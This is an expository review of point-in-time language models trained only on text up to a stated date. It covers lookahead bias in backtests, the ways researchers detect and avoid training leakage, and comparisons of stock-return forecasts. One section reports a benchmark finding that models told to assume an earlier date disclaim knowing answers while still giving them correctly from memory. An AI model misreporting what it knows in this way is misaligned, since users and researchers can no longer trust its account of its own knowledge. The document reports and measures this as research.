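# Chronologically Consistent Language Models for Testing AI Forecasts on Past Events

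## Why a language model cannot simply be tested on the past

A chronologically consistent language model, also called a point-in-time model, is trained only on text written up to a stated date, so later events can serve as a fair test of its forecasts. Researchers build such models because backtests, the usual way to test a forecasting method, are unreliable for ordinary language models. A backtest runs a method on past dates and scores its answers against what then happened. But a commercial model's training text runs up to a recent date, its knowledge cutoff, and most past events happened before then. If asked in 2026 about the business risks of 2020, such a model may reason from the situation in 2019 or repeat what it has read about 2020, and it is often impossible to tell which from the answer alone. Most of the research on this comes from finance and economics, where people depend on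 long backtests and have good records to run them on.

Sometimes a model's answer shows that it drew on knowledge of later events. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave Llama-2 70B the opening of each of 1,000 corporate earnings calls from September to November 2019. Llama-2 70B is an open model from Meta whose training text ran into 2022. They asked it for the company's risks in 2020 and told it to consider only information up to the call. In 6.8% of the answers, the model mentioned COVID-19, a term that did not exist at the time of the calls. *DatedGPT*, a poster by Yan and Tang on one of the point-in-time model series, cites the same figure as motivation.

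Subtler signs that a model knows about later events are harder to filter out. Sarkar and Vafa repeated the exercise with calls from 2018 and risks for 2019. The words "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2% of the answers for 2019, compared with 8.0% for 2020. When "supply chain" was added to the list, the shares rose to 19.7% for 2019 and 26.6% for 2020. A researcher can discard answers that mention COVID-19 but would not think to discard those that mention supply chains, though some of the extra mentions for 2020 presumably also come from the model's knowledge of the pandemic.

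Training leakage occurs when a model's training text contains material that reveals the outcomes on which the model is later tested. It causes lookahead bias, the error in a test score that arises when the forecaster had information from after the forecast date. Sarkar and Vafa define this bias statistically. They split an outcome into a part that was predictable from what people knew at the time and an unpredictable remainder, ε. A forecast based only on what people knew at the time cannot correlate with ε, so if Cov(forecast, ε) ≠ 0, the forecast used later information.

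That definition suggests testing a model on outcomes that were nearly impossible to predict beforehand. Sarkar and Vafa used close elections to the US House of Representatives, which social scientists commonly treat as coin flips. Given the two candidates' biographies, Llama-2 picked the winner 70 to 80% of the time, even in races decided by margins of 0.5% to 2%. A biography downloaded after the vote may itself contain traces of the result, so this test is less clean than the COVID-19 one. Both tests can show that a model used later information, but neither can rule it out, because a model that never mentions COVID-19 may still have used later information from its training data.

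According to *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025), a task is at risk only if knowing the future would change an analyst's answer. Pulling a company's name out of a document is safe. Judging whether a passage is "important" or whether its tone is positive seems just as mechanical, but it is at risk because hindsight affects the judgment.

### When a test on past data is valid

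Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, give the general condition. For any text *r*, let T record whether it was in the model's training set and D whether it is in the researcher's test set. There is no training leakage if the two are independent, that is, if learning that the researcher picked a text says nothing about whether the model trained on it:

$$q_r^{T\mid D}(t_r) = q_r^{T}(t_r)$$

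The right side is the probability that text *r* has the training status it actually has, in or out. The left side is the same probability given that *r* is in the test. Independence is slightly more than a valid test needs. The exact requirement is that any departure from it, weighted by the model's errors, averages out to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{r\,\in\,\text{test}} w_r\,L_r\Big]=0$$

The sum runs over the texts in the test set. For each text, *w* is the ratio of the left side of the first equation to its right side, minus 1, so it is zero under independence. *L* is the penalty for the model's prediction m̂(r) when the outcome was Y. If the test over-represents texts from the training set, and the model does unusually well on those, the sum is not zero and the measured score overstates the model's accuracy. Ludwig and colleagues compare this to omitted variable bias in a regression,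 where the omitted variable is what the model was trained on.

Whether the condition holds depends on what the researcher wants to claim as well as on the model. Suppose a researcher draws a random sample from all economics papers published between 2000 and 2020 and uses a model to predict their citations. The random draw is independent of the training set, so the condition holds even if the model was trained on every one of those papers. The score is then a fair estimate of the model's accuracy on that body of papers. It does not estimate accuracy on papers that have not been written yet, and a forecaster's claim is always about future cases like these.

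Suppose a model whose true forecasting accuracy is 60% is tested on 100 yes-or-no questions about past events, and its training text has given it the answers to 30 of them. It gets those 30 right, plus 60% of the other 70, which is 42, so its backtest score is 72%. In general, if a share *m* of the questions has leaked into the training text and true accuracy is *s*, the measured score is m + (1 − m)s, which is too high by m(1 − s). The overestimate is larger for weaker forecasters. With the same 30 answers leaked, a model that otherwise guesses at random would gain 15 points instead of 12.

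Nor can anyone work out a model's skill from its score alone. A score of 72% could come from a model with 72% skill and no leaked answers, or equally from one that knows 44 of 100 answers and flips a coin on the other 56. Leaked answers also distort comparisons between models, since a model with 65% skill and no leaked answers would lose to the leaky model with 60% skill.

Real leaks are also unlikely to be spread evenly over time. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama-3.3-70B the labels "up", "down" and "unknown", and used the probability it assigned to the first two to measure its propensity to look ahead. The measure was close to zero for the great majority of earnings calls, but its average peaked in 2020, with a second peak in 2008, both crisis years when a good forecast would have been most valuable.

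### Changing the questions or the text

*Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models* (Engelberg, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the problem in finance, sorts the remedies into those that change the text the model reads and those that change the model. Researchers also use two easier safeguards that change neither. They test only on events after the knowledge cutoff, or they instruct the model to answer as of a past date.

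Waiting for new events is the most convincing of these where it is possible. Once a developer has published and frozen a model's weights, the training set cannot include any document written later, so the condition above holds automatically. But waiting can take a long time, because results from a short test period may not be enough to distinguish skill from luck. It also cannot show how well a model would have forecast past events such as the 2008 financial crisis.

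For closed models, it is also hard to know when the usable test period begins. *FinCutBench* (2026), a benchmark that locates the end of a model's financial knowledge by asking it about dated facts, put the boundary for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at June 2026, two months after the official cutoff of 30 April. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap was four months. Anyone testing Astra in early December 2026 therefore had about five months of events to use. Even a measured boundary does not guarantee that the model saw no later data. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the boundary was February 2025, the same date through which Anthropic calls the model's knowledge reliable, but the training data continued to July.

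Masking tests a model on past events but hides the details that identify them. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) replaced company names in news headlines so that the model could not connect a headline with what it knew of the company's later fortunes. This removes lookahead bias, but it also removes what they called the distraction effect, in which the model's general knowledge about a named company may help or hurt its reading of a headline. If results change after masking, lookahead bias is therefore only one possible reason.

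Deleting names also hides a firm's identity less well from models than from people. When Sarkar and Vafa deleted the firm's name from segments of 100 earnings calls, GPT-4 identified the firm 70% of the time, and 61% when they deleted product names too. In a separate test with years and months removed, the model's guesses at the year had a correlation of 0.79 with the true year. Deleting more of the text removes context that affects its meaning. In their example, "slow and steady" may predict different outcomes for a manufacturer and a technology firm.

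Entity neutering is a more thorough version. Mullins, a researcher at UC San Diego, and coauthors have one language model repeatedly mask identifying terms and paraphrase the text until an independent model fails to recognise the company. After they did this to more than 500,000 financial news articles, ChatGPT and other models named the right firm no more often than chance. Among the articles that passed, the neutered text had the same sentiment as the original more than 90% of the time. That seems a good answer to the 70% problem, though it requires many extra model calls per article. But it suits tasks where the identity is incidental. Ludwig and colleagues note that it is not obvious what to mask in bills in Congress, and a question about who will win a particular election cannot be made anonymous.

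### Telling the model what day it is

The easiest safeguard is to tell the model in the prompt to assume that today is a given date and to use no later information. This has some effect on what models write. They named COVID-19 in 6.8% of answers with an instruction of this kind and in 12.2% without it.

Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date does little to stop it from retrieving text it has memorized. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of the descriptions of congressional bills and asked for the rest. The model completed 344 of them word for word, and 330 when told to ignore everything after the bill's introduction. With 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, the date instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73. These completions are better evidence of memorization than the paper's other result, that GPT-4o predicted whether a bill would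 pass with 91.2% accuracy for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. So few bills pass that answering "no" every time would have scored 92.6% and 94.0%.

The most direct test is FinDendro, a benchmark from *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that compares what models can answer with what they report knowing. It holds 2,226 dated US facts from 1999 to 2026: monthly economic series such as inflation and unemployment, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and Federal Reserve rate decisions. Each question is multiple choice. In one version, the model picks a value. In another, every value appears twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing. To keep easy answers from counting as knowledge, Qian and colleagues measured accuracy on only 1,340 facts, excluding numbers that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's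 value, and weighted the Fed decisions so that always answering "unchanged" would score low. Chance accuracy on the remaining facts is about 27%.

GPT-5 answered 76% of these controlled facts correctly but chose the "I know this value" option for only 38% of the full set. The choice was informative, since accuracy was 95% when it chose that option and 61% when it did not, but 61% is still more than twice chance. If a researcher had kept only the controlled facts for which GPT-5 did not choose that option, from the period its knowledge covers, it would still have answered 75% of them correctly, compared with 33% for facts from after that period.

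Qian and colleagues then asked for predictions, with and without a declared date at the end of the month before the fact:

| Model | Answers marked "already know": no date → past date | Accuracy: no date → past date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |

Telling the models that it was an earlier date almost eliminated their claims to know the answers, except in DeepSeek's case, but changed no model's accuracy by more than a point. Told that it was 31 December 2020, GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021 but gave 55.51 as its prediction, which was exactly right. Under the same date instruction, GPT-5 got 83% of the controlled facts right inside its knowledge window and 39% beyond it. The 39% probably includes some honest extrapolation of trends,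 but most of the difference between the two figures comes from memory rather than forecasting skill.

The benchmark covers one country and a narrow kind of fact, and the four large models it tested were no longer the newest when it appeared. Recalling a precise share price also differs from having a vague sense of how a crisis turned out. Still, the result fits the earlier ones, and a prompt that cannot erase an exact price seems unlikely to erase that vaguer knowledge.

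### Changing the model

The remaining option is to train a model only on text written before the events it will be tested on. This method doesn't require disguising the text or relying on the model to ignore what it knows, and it allows testing on decades of past events. Sarkar and Vafa add that the training text must also be chosen without hindsight. For example, a corpus of old news covering only companies that still exist today would reveal that those companies survived, even if every article predates the test.

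Each cutoff for a point-in-time model needs its own carefully dated corpus and its own training run, as *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) points out, and an early cutoff excludes most of the text that makes modern models good. Kelly and Schwab (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, say that earlier efforts typically lagged substantially behind unrestricted models. Qian and colleagues found similar weakness when they tested three families of point-in-time models, with at most 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on FinDendro. The models often picked the first option whatever the question. When scored instead by which answer they rated most likely, they got 25 to 30% right, roughly chance, both before and after their cutoffs. These scores show no sign of a leak, but they don't prove that the cutoffs are clean, because models that recall so little from before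 their cutoffs would score near chance even if some later text had leaked into their training.

Language models with historical cutoffs existed before anyone proposed using them to avoid lookahead bias. One from 2022 used a multilingual corpus ending in 1914. The first series meant for dated analysis appeared in 2024. They were Sarkar's StoriesLM, whose vintages (the dated members of a series) end in 1963, and Time Machine GPT, from Felix Drinkall and colleagues. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to modern financial data with ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, whose vintages run from 1999 to 2024.

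## How the models are built and checked for leaks

Developers of a point-in-time model date the training text, train the model on it, tune the model to follow instructions, and check it for leaks. Information from after the model's cutoff date can enter at any of the first three steps.

### Dating the text

Most large text collections do not record when their documents were written. Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024), in *Time Machine GPT*, therefore used two sources with reliable dates. One was a public collection of English news articles from 2007 to 2022. The other was Wikipedia, which keeps past versions of its pages, so they could rebuild the encyclopedia as it stood on 31 December of each year.

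The data set for each year from 2011 to 2022 contained 2.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 60% from news and 40% from Wikipedia. The news came from the preceding five years, and the newest articles were about 2.7 times as likely to be included as the oldest. Each set also included the 10,000 articles that Wikipedia listed as most important at the end of that year, so hindsight did not affect the choice.

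He et al. went further back, first training ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT on 7 billion tokens of web pages, archived news and scientific publications from before 2000. Archives like these can contain wrong dates. For example, if scanning software misreads the date on a printed document, a text from 2003 could end up in the 1999 model's training data.

DatedGPT and the PIT series use versions of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. FineWeb records when Common Crawl, a project that archives the web, downloaded each page. A page must have existed by this crawl date, so a model trained only on pages downloaded by 2015 cannot have learned anything later from them. But as Yan and Tang point out, a page downloaded in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s.

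FineWeb dates each page by when it was crawled, which can be long after it was written. This doesn't let text from after the cutoff into the training data, but it means that DatedGPT-2015 is not a record of what people were writing in 2015. Neighbouring vintages differ partly because the crawler reached some old text a year later. Kelly and Schwab describe FineWeb's dates as publication dates, which is wrong but doesn't hide any leaks, since a page can't be crawled before its text is published. Yan and Tang also round the dates to the year, so DatedGPT-2020 may include text from December 2020 and is only safe to test on events from 2021 onwards.

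### Training forward in time

It would be cheaper to take a modern model and give it extra training on old text. Drinkall and colleagues tested this shortcut by training copies of their 2022 model on another 1 billion tokens from earlier years' data. They then compared the copies with the true vintages by perplexity, a measure of how surprised a model is by a text. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

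$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was about as unsure as if it had to pick among 20 equally likely tokens.

Drinkall and colleagues measured perplexity on the names of 310 national leaders who took office between 2013 and 2020. The retrained copies had lower perplexity on these names than the true vintages did, well before the leaders took office. They also had lower perplexity on "COVID-19" and "coronavirus" before the pandemic. Extra training on old text therefore does not erase what a model has already learned, so a clean vintage has to be trained either from scratch or from an older clean vintage.

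ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT take the second route. He and colleagues first trained a 1999 vintage of each. Since 7 billion tokens is very little by modern standards, they repeated the same text about 10 times for ChronoGPT and more than 70 times for ChronoBERT. ChronoBERT is a smaller model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. They then trained the 1999 models on text from 2000 to produce the 2000 vintages, and continued this way to 2024, using another 65 billion tokens. ChronoGPT had 124 million parameters in the March 2025 draft of the paper and 1.55 billion in the July 2025 draft. The ChronoGPT figures in this section are for the larger version.

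Building each vintage on the last saves computing time, but a misdated document in the 1999 text affects all 26 vintages. Later vintages have also had more training than earlier ones, and more varied text from 2013, when He and colleagues began adding Common Crawl pages. If the 2020 vintage does better than the 2005 one on a task, the cause may therefore be better language skills rather than knowledge of later events.

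Yan and Tang avoided this problem by training twelve separate DatedGPT models, each with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 100 billion tokens apiece. Kelly and Schwab instead trained a single model, PIT-4B, on 1 trillion tokens in date order and saved a copy after each year's text. This one run produced every yearly copy in about 28,000 GPU-hours, but the 2013 copy was saved early in training and the 2024 copy near the end.

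Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, trained six models of 480 million parameters, each on a different two-year slice of web text from 2013 to 2024. For a dated question, their system switches off every model whose slice ends after that date and combines the predictions of the rest.

| Series | Cutoffs | Parameters | Tokens processed | How each vintage is made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Machine GPT | 2011–2022 | 117 million | 2.5 billion each | From scratch |
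| ChronoBERT | 1999–2024 | 149 million | 460 billion for 1999, 525 billion by 2024 | Continued from the year before |
| ChronoGPT (July 2025 draft) | 1999–2024 | 1.55 billion | 71 billion for 1999, then yearly additions | Continued from the year before |
| DatedGPT | 2013–2024 | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion each | From scratch |
| PIT-4B | 2013–2024 | 4.2 billion | 1 trillion over the whole run | Saved during one run |

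PIT-4B is the largest model in the table, but *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of lookahead bias in finance, lists commercial point-in-time models from PiT-Inference with more than 500 billion parameters.

### Instruction data without hindsight

At this stage, a model can only continue a text. To make it answer requests, developers use instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and answers. Present-day people or recent language models wrote most of the available examples, so this tuning can reintroduce the later knowledge that developers excluded by restricting the training text by date. For example, a 1999 model could learn about smartphones from the example answers.

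He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, dealt with this by screening existing examples. They asked GPT-4.1 to flag any conversation that mentioned something created after 1999, or a subject that existed earlier but became important only after 1999, and to flag anything doubtful. They kept only the examples that it passed with a confidence score of 10 out of 10, which left about 425,000. Every vintage of ChronoGPT-Instruct, from 1999 to 2024, gets this same pre-2000 set.

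The screen is strict about topics, but hindsight can also affect an answer that mentions nothing new. For example, a recent model might write an answer about mortgages that emphasizes the risk of mass default. Everything in it could have been written in 1999, but the emphasis may come from knowledge of the 2008 financial crisis. He and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.1 may misclassify some examples, but even a perfect topic classifier would have trouble detecting hindsight in an answer's emphasis.

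Yan and Tang instead generated new examples from old documents. For each year, a small language model, Qwen3-4B, picked suitable pages from that year's training text. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then turned each page into question-and-answer pairs, using only words from the page and a fixed list of function words such as conjunctions and pronouns. A script removed any pair that contained other words, which left about 60,000 pairs per year.

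The rule keeps out new names and terms more reliably than a classifier's judgment, but it can still let through new claims made with words from the source document. If a page from 2016 names both presidential candidates and includes the word "won", a model whose training data included the result could state it without breaking the rule. Yan and Tang's conclusion that the pairs contain no information beyond the source document is therefore too strong. Such leaks are probably rare, because DeepSeek is instructed to use only the page, but a vocabulary check would not catch them.

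The strictness does not seem to make the data less useful. When Yan and Tang tuned PIT-4B's 2024 vintage on their examples, it averaged 44.0 across seven benchmarks, compared with 40.3 for Kelly and Schwab's own tuned version.

Kelly and Schwab's version also has a weaker filter. They used GPT-5-nano to remove statements that could become outdated, such as who is president, but this does not check whether a statement was known at the cutoff. Their prompt gives "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering" as an example to keep because the fact will not change. But React 18, a version of a popular web programming tool, came out in 2022, so a 2013 vintage tuned on such examples could learn about software released nine years after its cutoff. The untuned PIT models do not have this problem.

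### Checking for leaks

He and colleagues checked ChronoGPT-Instruct by asking it to complete sentences about the future. One prompt listed three US presidents in order, with the years they took office, and left the next name blank. They tested all 26 vintages on six elections between 1992 and 2024. The models gave the right name in 67 of 83 attempts for elections within a vintage's knowledge window, and in none of 73 attempts for later elections.

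A second set of prompts covered six events: the Enron scandal, SARS, the subprime mortgage crisis, the Brexit referendum, COVID-19 and the release of ChatGPT. The models got 76 of 80 right within their windows and 0 of 76 after them. Some answers changed between vintages as hoped. For example, given a sentence about the economy in 2008 that broke off after "subprime mortgage", the 2007 vintage continued with "market" and the 2008 vintage with "crisis".

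The untuned ChronoGPT correctly named a future president 4 times out of 78. In all four cases, a vintage from 2017 to 2020 named Donald Trump for 2025. But the same vintages also named Trump for 2021, when the answer was Joe Biden. They were probably repeating the latest president in their training data, as He and colleagues suggest.

The result of 0 out of 73 is weaker evidence than 73 independent attempts would provide, because the attempts cover only five different elections and each vintage was built from the one before. If all 73 were independent, the result would show with 95% confidence that the models can name a later president less than about 4% of the time. With five independent attempts, that limit would be 45%.

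The tuned models also fail to name presidents who were certainly in their training text. Every ChronoGPT-Instruct vintage from 2015 to 2024 answered "George W." when the right answer was Barack Obama. A small leak could therefore easily go unnoticed, as with the near-chance scores on FinDendro.

Yan and Tang used a broader check, measuring each untuned DatedGPT model's perplexity on quarterly news headlines about listed companies from 2013 to 2024. The 2020 vintage's perplexity began a steady rise around its cutoff, and the other vintages showed the same pattern at their own cutoffs. This is good evidence that no large body of later text got into the training data. The check is less useful for finding small leaks, because a few misdated articles would barely move an average over many headlines. Yan and Tang also ran it before instruction tuning, so it would not detect anything that the tuning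 examples added. Kelly and Schwab report no such check for PIT and rely on the date filter.

Leaks of obscure facts are the hardest to check for. A backtest on stock returns may depend on whether a mid-sized company missed its profit forecast, and prompts about presidents cannot show whether a model's training data included that. Researchers mainly use ChronoBERT to produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text, and a separate statistical model then makes the forecast from them. Prompts could therefore miss leaked information that affects the embeddings but that ChronoBERT is too weak to put into words.

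Later knowledge can also enter through the tools that developers use to prepare the text. He and colleagues kept only documents that a classifier released in 2024 rated highly for educational quality, and DatedGPT's text went through a similar filter. Even if all the pages date from 1998, they were selected with a 2024 tool. Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, can also introduce later knowledge. They typically give common words their own token, so a vocabulary built from recent text reflects which names later became common. Drinkall and colleagues used the type of tokenizer introduced with GPT-2 in 2019. If they also reused GPT-2's vocabulary, the vocabulary of their 2011 vintage dates from eight years after its cutoff.

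These effects are probably small compared with the effect of a leaked news article, but none of the papers on these series measures them. One way would be to train the same vintage twice, once with modern tools and once with tools built only from older text.

### What the cutoff costs in ability

Kelly and Schwab ask how much performance researchers must give up to eliminate lookahead bias, and their answer is "very little". Their own results are less encouraging. They compared PIT-4B with open models that have no date restriction, Gemma from Google and LLaMA from Meta. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four of their seven tests, and the average over all seven:

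| Model | PIQA (physical common sense) | HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | ARC-easy (school science) | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT-2024 | 66.5 | 43.9 | 60.4 | 52.5 | 48.9 |
| PIT-4B-2024 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 63.0 | 54.4 | 58.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 74.8 | 62.0 | 66.4 | 72.2 | 58.5 |
| LLaMA-7B | 79.7 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 72.1 | 66.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 80.0 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 81.8 | 69.2 |

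PIT-4B is close to the best models on the first two tests but 27 points behind Gemma-3-4B on school science. Its average is about the same as Gemma-3-1B's, though Gemma-3-1B is a quarter of its size. Random guessing would score about 36% on the seven tests, so PIT-4B's lead over guessing is only two-thirds as large as Gemma-3-4B's.

However, the PIT model in this comparison is the 2024 vintage, whose training text runs to December 2024, so the date limit excluded almost no text. The gap must come mostly from other differences, such as the amount and quality of the training text. Kelly and Schwab attribute it to scale, which is plausible, but a comparison that uses only the latest vintage cannot show how much an early cutoff reduces ability.

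DatedGPT gives better evidence on this, because every vintage had the same amount of training. On a different set of seven benchmarks, the tuned models averaged 39.4 for the 2013 vintage and 41.8 for the 2024 one, so moving the cutoff eleven years earlier lowered the average by about two points. Before 2013, the shortage of text matters more. ChronoGPT-1999 levelled off at 37% on HellaSwag despite further passes over the same text, while GPT-2 XL, an unrestricted model of similar size from 2019, scored 48%. "Very little" may be a fair description for cutoffs from 2013 onwards, compared with an unrestricted model given the same training budget, but it is not for 1999.

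Dividing training text by date lowers benchmark scores even when all of the text is used. With all six of its models switched on, TiMoE averaged 49.6% on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.5% for a single model that Faro and colleagues trained on the same text without dividing it.

These models are also limited by their small size. DatedGPT scores between 23% and 26% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge where guessing gets 25%. SmolLM-1.7B, a slightly larger model with no date restriction, gets only 27%, so the cutoff is not the main reason for DatedGPT's low scores.

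Time Machine GPT, the smallest of the generative series, also scores near chance on HellaSwag and PIQA. Its average over five tests is higher than GPT-2's, largely because of a pronoun test on which all twelve vintages score exactly 63.46%. Two of the comparison models score 36.54% on that test. The two scores add up to 100%, as would be expected if the Time Machine models gave the same answer to every question and the other two models always gave the opposite answer.

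## Backtests with and without knowledge of the future

Researchers measure lookahead bias by running the same backtest with two kinds of model and comparing the scores. The first is a real-time series, in which each year's forecasts come from a model whose training text ends the year before. The second is a model whose training text extends past the forecast dates. If the second scores higher, it may be because it has knowledge of the future, but it may also just be better at interpreting text.

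Most of these comparisons use the same task, predicting a company's next stock return from news about it. Engelberg and colleagues also use it in their December 2026 survey to illustrate both masking and point-in-time models. They treat the size of the bias as something to measure separately for each application, so results on stock returns may not hold for elections or wars.

Researchers get these forecasts from either embeddings or prompts. With embeddings, they fit a regression that relates past embeddings of company news to the returns that followed, and the regression makes the forecast. With prompts, they ask the model whether a headline is good or bad for the share price, so the model makes the judgment itself. In both cases, they form a hypothetical portfolio that buys the stocks with the best forecasts and bets against those with the worst. They score it by its Sharpe ratio, which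 is its average return divided by its volatility.

### Backtests with embeddings

He and colleagues used Dow Jones headlines from January 2007 to July 2023 and set the first year aside to fit the regression. For each trading day, they combined all the headlines about a company into one embedding and used it to predict the company's return on the following day. They fitted a separate regression for each month and forecast with the average of all earlier months' regressions, so this step used no future returns either. The portfolio bought the 10% of stocks with the highest forecasts and bet against the 10% with the lowest.

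| Model | Training text ends | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | December 2023 | 4.90 |
| ChronoBERT, real-time series | Year before each forecast | 4.80 |
| ChronoGPT, real-time series | Year before each forecast | 4.48 |
| BERT | October 2018 | 4.18 |
| FinBERT | December 2019 | 3.86 |
| StoriesLM | December 1963 | 3.42 |

The gap between Llama 3.1 and ChronoBERT was not statistically significant (p = 0.315), and He and colleagues concluded that lookahead bias in this task is modest. Llama has 54 times as many parameters as ChronoBERT, and its training data extended past every forecast date. Both should have improved its forecasts.

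StoriesLM reached 70% of Llama's Sharpe ratio even though its training text ended in 1963. Much of the predictability therefore requires no knowledge of modern companies, as long as a regression can learn from recent returns which kinds of wording matter. *The Information Content of News Embeddings* (2026) gives similar evidence for ChronoGPT-1999. Forecasts from its embeddings were related to next-day returns over 2004–2025 (t = 21.1, or 21 standard errors from zero), and still were in 2023–2025 (t = 5.8), about 25 years after its cutoff. These results show that news predicts returns, but they don't measure how much a leak of future information would add.

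The comparison with Llama does not fully resolve that either, because the models differ in design. ChronoBERT reads text in both directions, which suits embeddings, while Llama and ChronoGPT read from left to right. ChronoGPT did significantly worse than Llama (p = 0.027), but the version tested had only 124 million parameters, so its size could explain the gap.

Comparing vintages of the same model avoids this problem. He and colleagues ran every ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT vintage over the whole period and found similar performance throughout. They later did the same with ChronoGPT-Instruct, and argued that if the bias were large, the 2024 vintage would have performed best in every period, which it did not.

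However, they also suggest that a vintage is better at reading the news of its own time, when phrases such as "meme stocks" had a particular meaning. If so, a later vintage might lose as much from misreading old news as it gains from knowing what happened next, and the vintages would score similarly despite the bias from that knowledge.

Kelly, Schwab and colleagues compared vintages of a larger model, PIT-4B, on Dow Jones news from 2014 to May 2020. They removed the part of each embedding that standard company characteristics could explain, then predicted monthly instead of daily returns. The real-time series performed about as well as the final vintage, and most PIT-4B Sharpe ratios were between 1.0 and 1.5.

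They also measured the return each portfolio earned beyond what holding the other could explain. For the untuned models, the real-time series added 3.5% a year to the final vintage, and the final vintage added 3.7% to the real-time series. Neither figure was significant at the 5% level. Kelly and colleagues' explanation is that language models learn to predict the next word, not returns, so extra text from the future may change the embeddings without making them more useful for investing. That is plausible, but the test covers only six and a half years. A Sharpe ratio measured over that period has a standard error of about 0.4, so the test could miss a moderate bias.

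### Memory without a measurable gain

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, looked for the bias outside the stock market. They first tested whether models remembered US economic growth by giving each model only a quarter's date and asking whether GDP had grown at an annual rate above 2%. The score was the chance that a model rated a strong quarter above a weak one, so guessing has an expected score of 0.5.

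Seven modern open models scored between 0.66 and 0.83, and the real-time ChronoGPT series scored 0.48. ChronoGPT-2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onwards, which its training data could not have covered, so a score above 0.5 does not prove memory. But six of the seven modern models beat the real-time series by more than chance would explain.

Arunkumar and colleagues then had the models read statements and minutes from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and added these readings to a statistical estimate of current GDP growth. They compared models that had read text from after the forecast date with the real-time series. The effect on the typical forecast error ranged from a 0.9% increase to a 3.4% reduction. With only 50 quarters of data, the test could not reliably detect reductions smaller than about 9 to 13%. When they left out 2021, all the apparent gains disappeared.

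The modern models remembered which years were strong, but this test cannot show whether that memory helped them forecast. The underlying estimate was also no better than the average of past growth, so it was poorly suited to detecting an improvement. The result is consistent with no bias and with a bias of several percent.

### Backtests with prompts

Yan, Tang and colleagues found what looks like a large bias. They asked each model whether each of 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 was good, bad or neutral news for the share price. They scored the answers as +1, −1 or 0 and measured how well the scores predicted the next day's return, after adjusting for each company's average return and each day's overall market movement.

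The table compares each real-time series with the 2024 vintage of the same model, whose training data extends past almost all the forecast dates. The effect is in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of next-day return per standard deviation of the model's score.

| Model | Effect: real-time → 2024 | Sharpe ratio: real-time → 2024 | Lookahead premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, tuned | 28.3 → 33.0 | 3.20 → 3.65 | 26.4 |
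| DatedGPT, untuned | 4.9 → 5.9 | 0.78 → 1.27 | 7.7 |
| PIT-4B, untuned | 29.6 → 32.7 | 3.37 → 3.52 | 40.1 |
| PIT-4B, tuned | 5.9 → 9.7 | 0.86 → 1.46 | 12.2 |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | 5.8 → not significant | 0.59 → 1.22 | Not significant |

The tuned DatedGPT gives the cleanest comparison because all its vintages had the same amount of training. Its 2024 vintage had an effect about a sixth larger than the real-time series and a Sharpe ratio 0.45 higher. Over eleven years, a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.3, so part of that gap could be luck, but the later vintage had the higher Sharpe ratio in all five rows.

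The last column gives Yan and colleagues' main evidence, the lookahead premium. This is the extra predictive power they attribute to a vintage being trained on text from after the forecast date. The premium is 26.4 basis points (t = 10.65) for the tuned DatedGPT and 40.1 basis points for PIT-4B, even though Kelly and colleagues found almost no loss in performance from using the real-time versions of PIT-4B.

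The disagreement between the two studies comes mostly from the premium test, which gives 40.1 basis points for a pair of models whose separate effects differ by only 3.1. The studies roughly agree on Sharpe ratios, since Yan and colleagues' ratios for the untuned PIT-4B, 3.37 and 3.52, are also close together. The studies' differences in task, method and period therefore can't be the main explanation. Kelly and colleagues predicted monthly returns from embeddings, where a regression can make up for differences between models, whereas Yan and colleagues predicted daily returns from the models' own judgments.

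### What the premium test measures

Yan and colleagues' test is a regression of the next day's return, *r*, on two quantities:

$$r=\beta_1 s_f+\beta_2(s_b-s_f)+\varepsilon$$

Here *s_f* is the real-time series' score for a headline and *s_b* is the latest vintage's score. (The adjustments for company and day are left out.) Yan and colleagues treat the difference between the two scores as the information that only the later model has, so they read a positive β₂ as lookahead bias. But the equation can be rearranged:

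$$r=(\beta_1-\beta_2)\,s_f+\beta_2\,s_b+\varepsilon$$

β₂ is therefore just the weight that the later model's score gets when the earlier model's score is also available. A second opinion is usually worth something, even if the second reader knows nothing extra.

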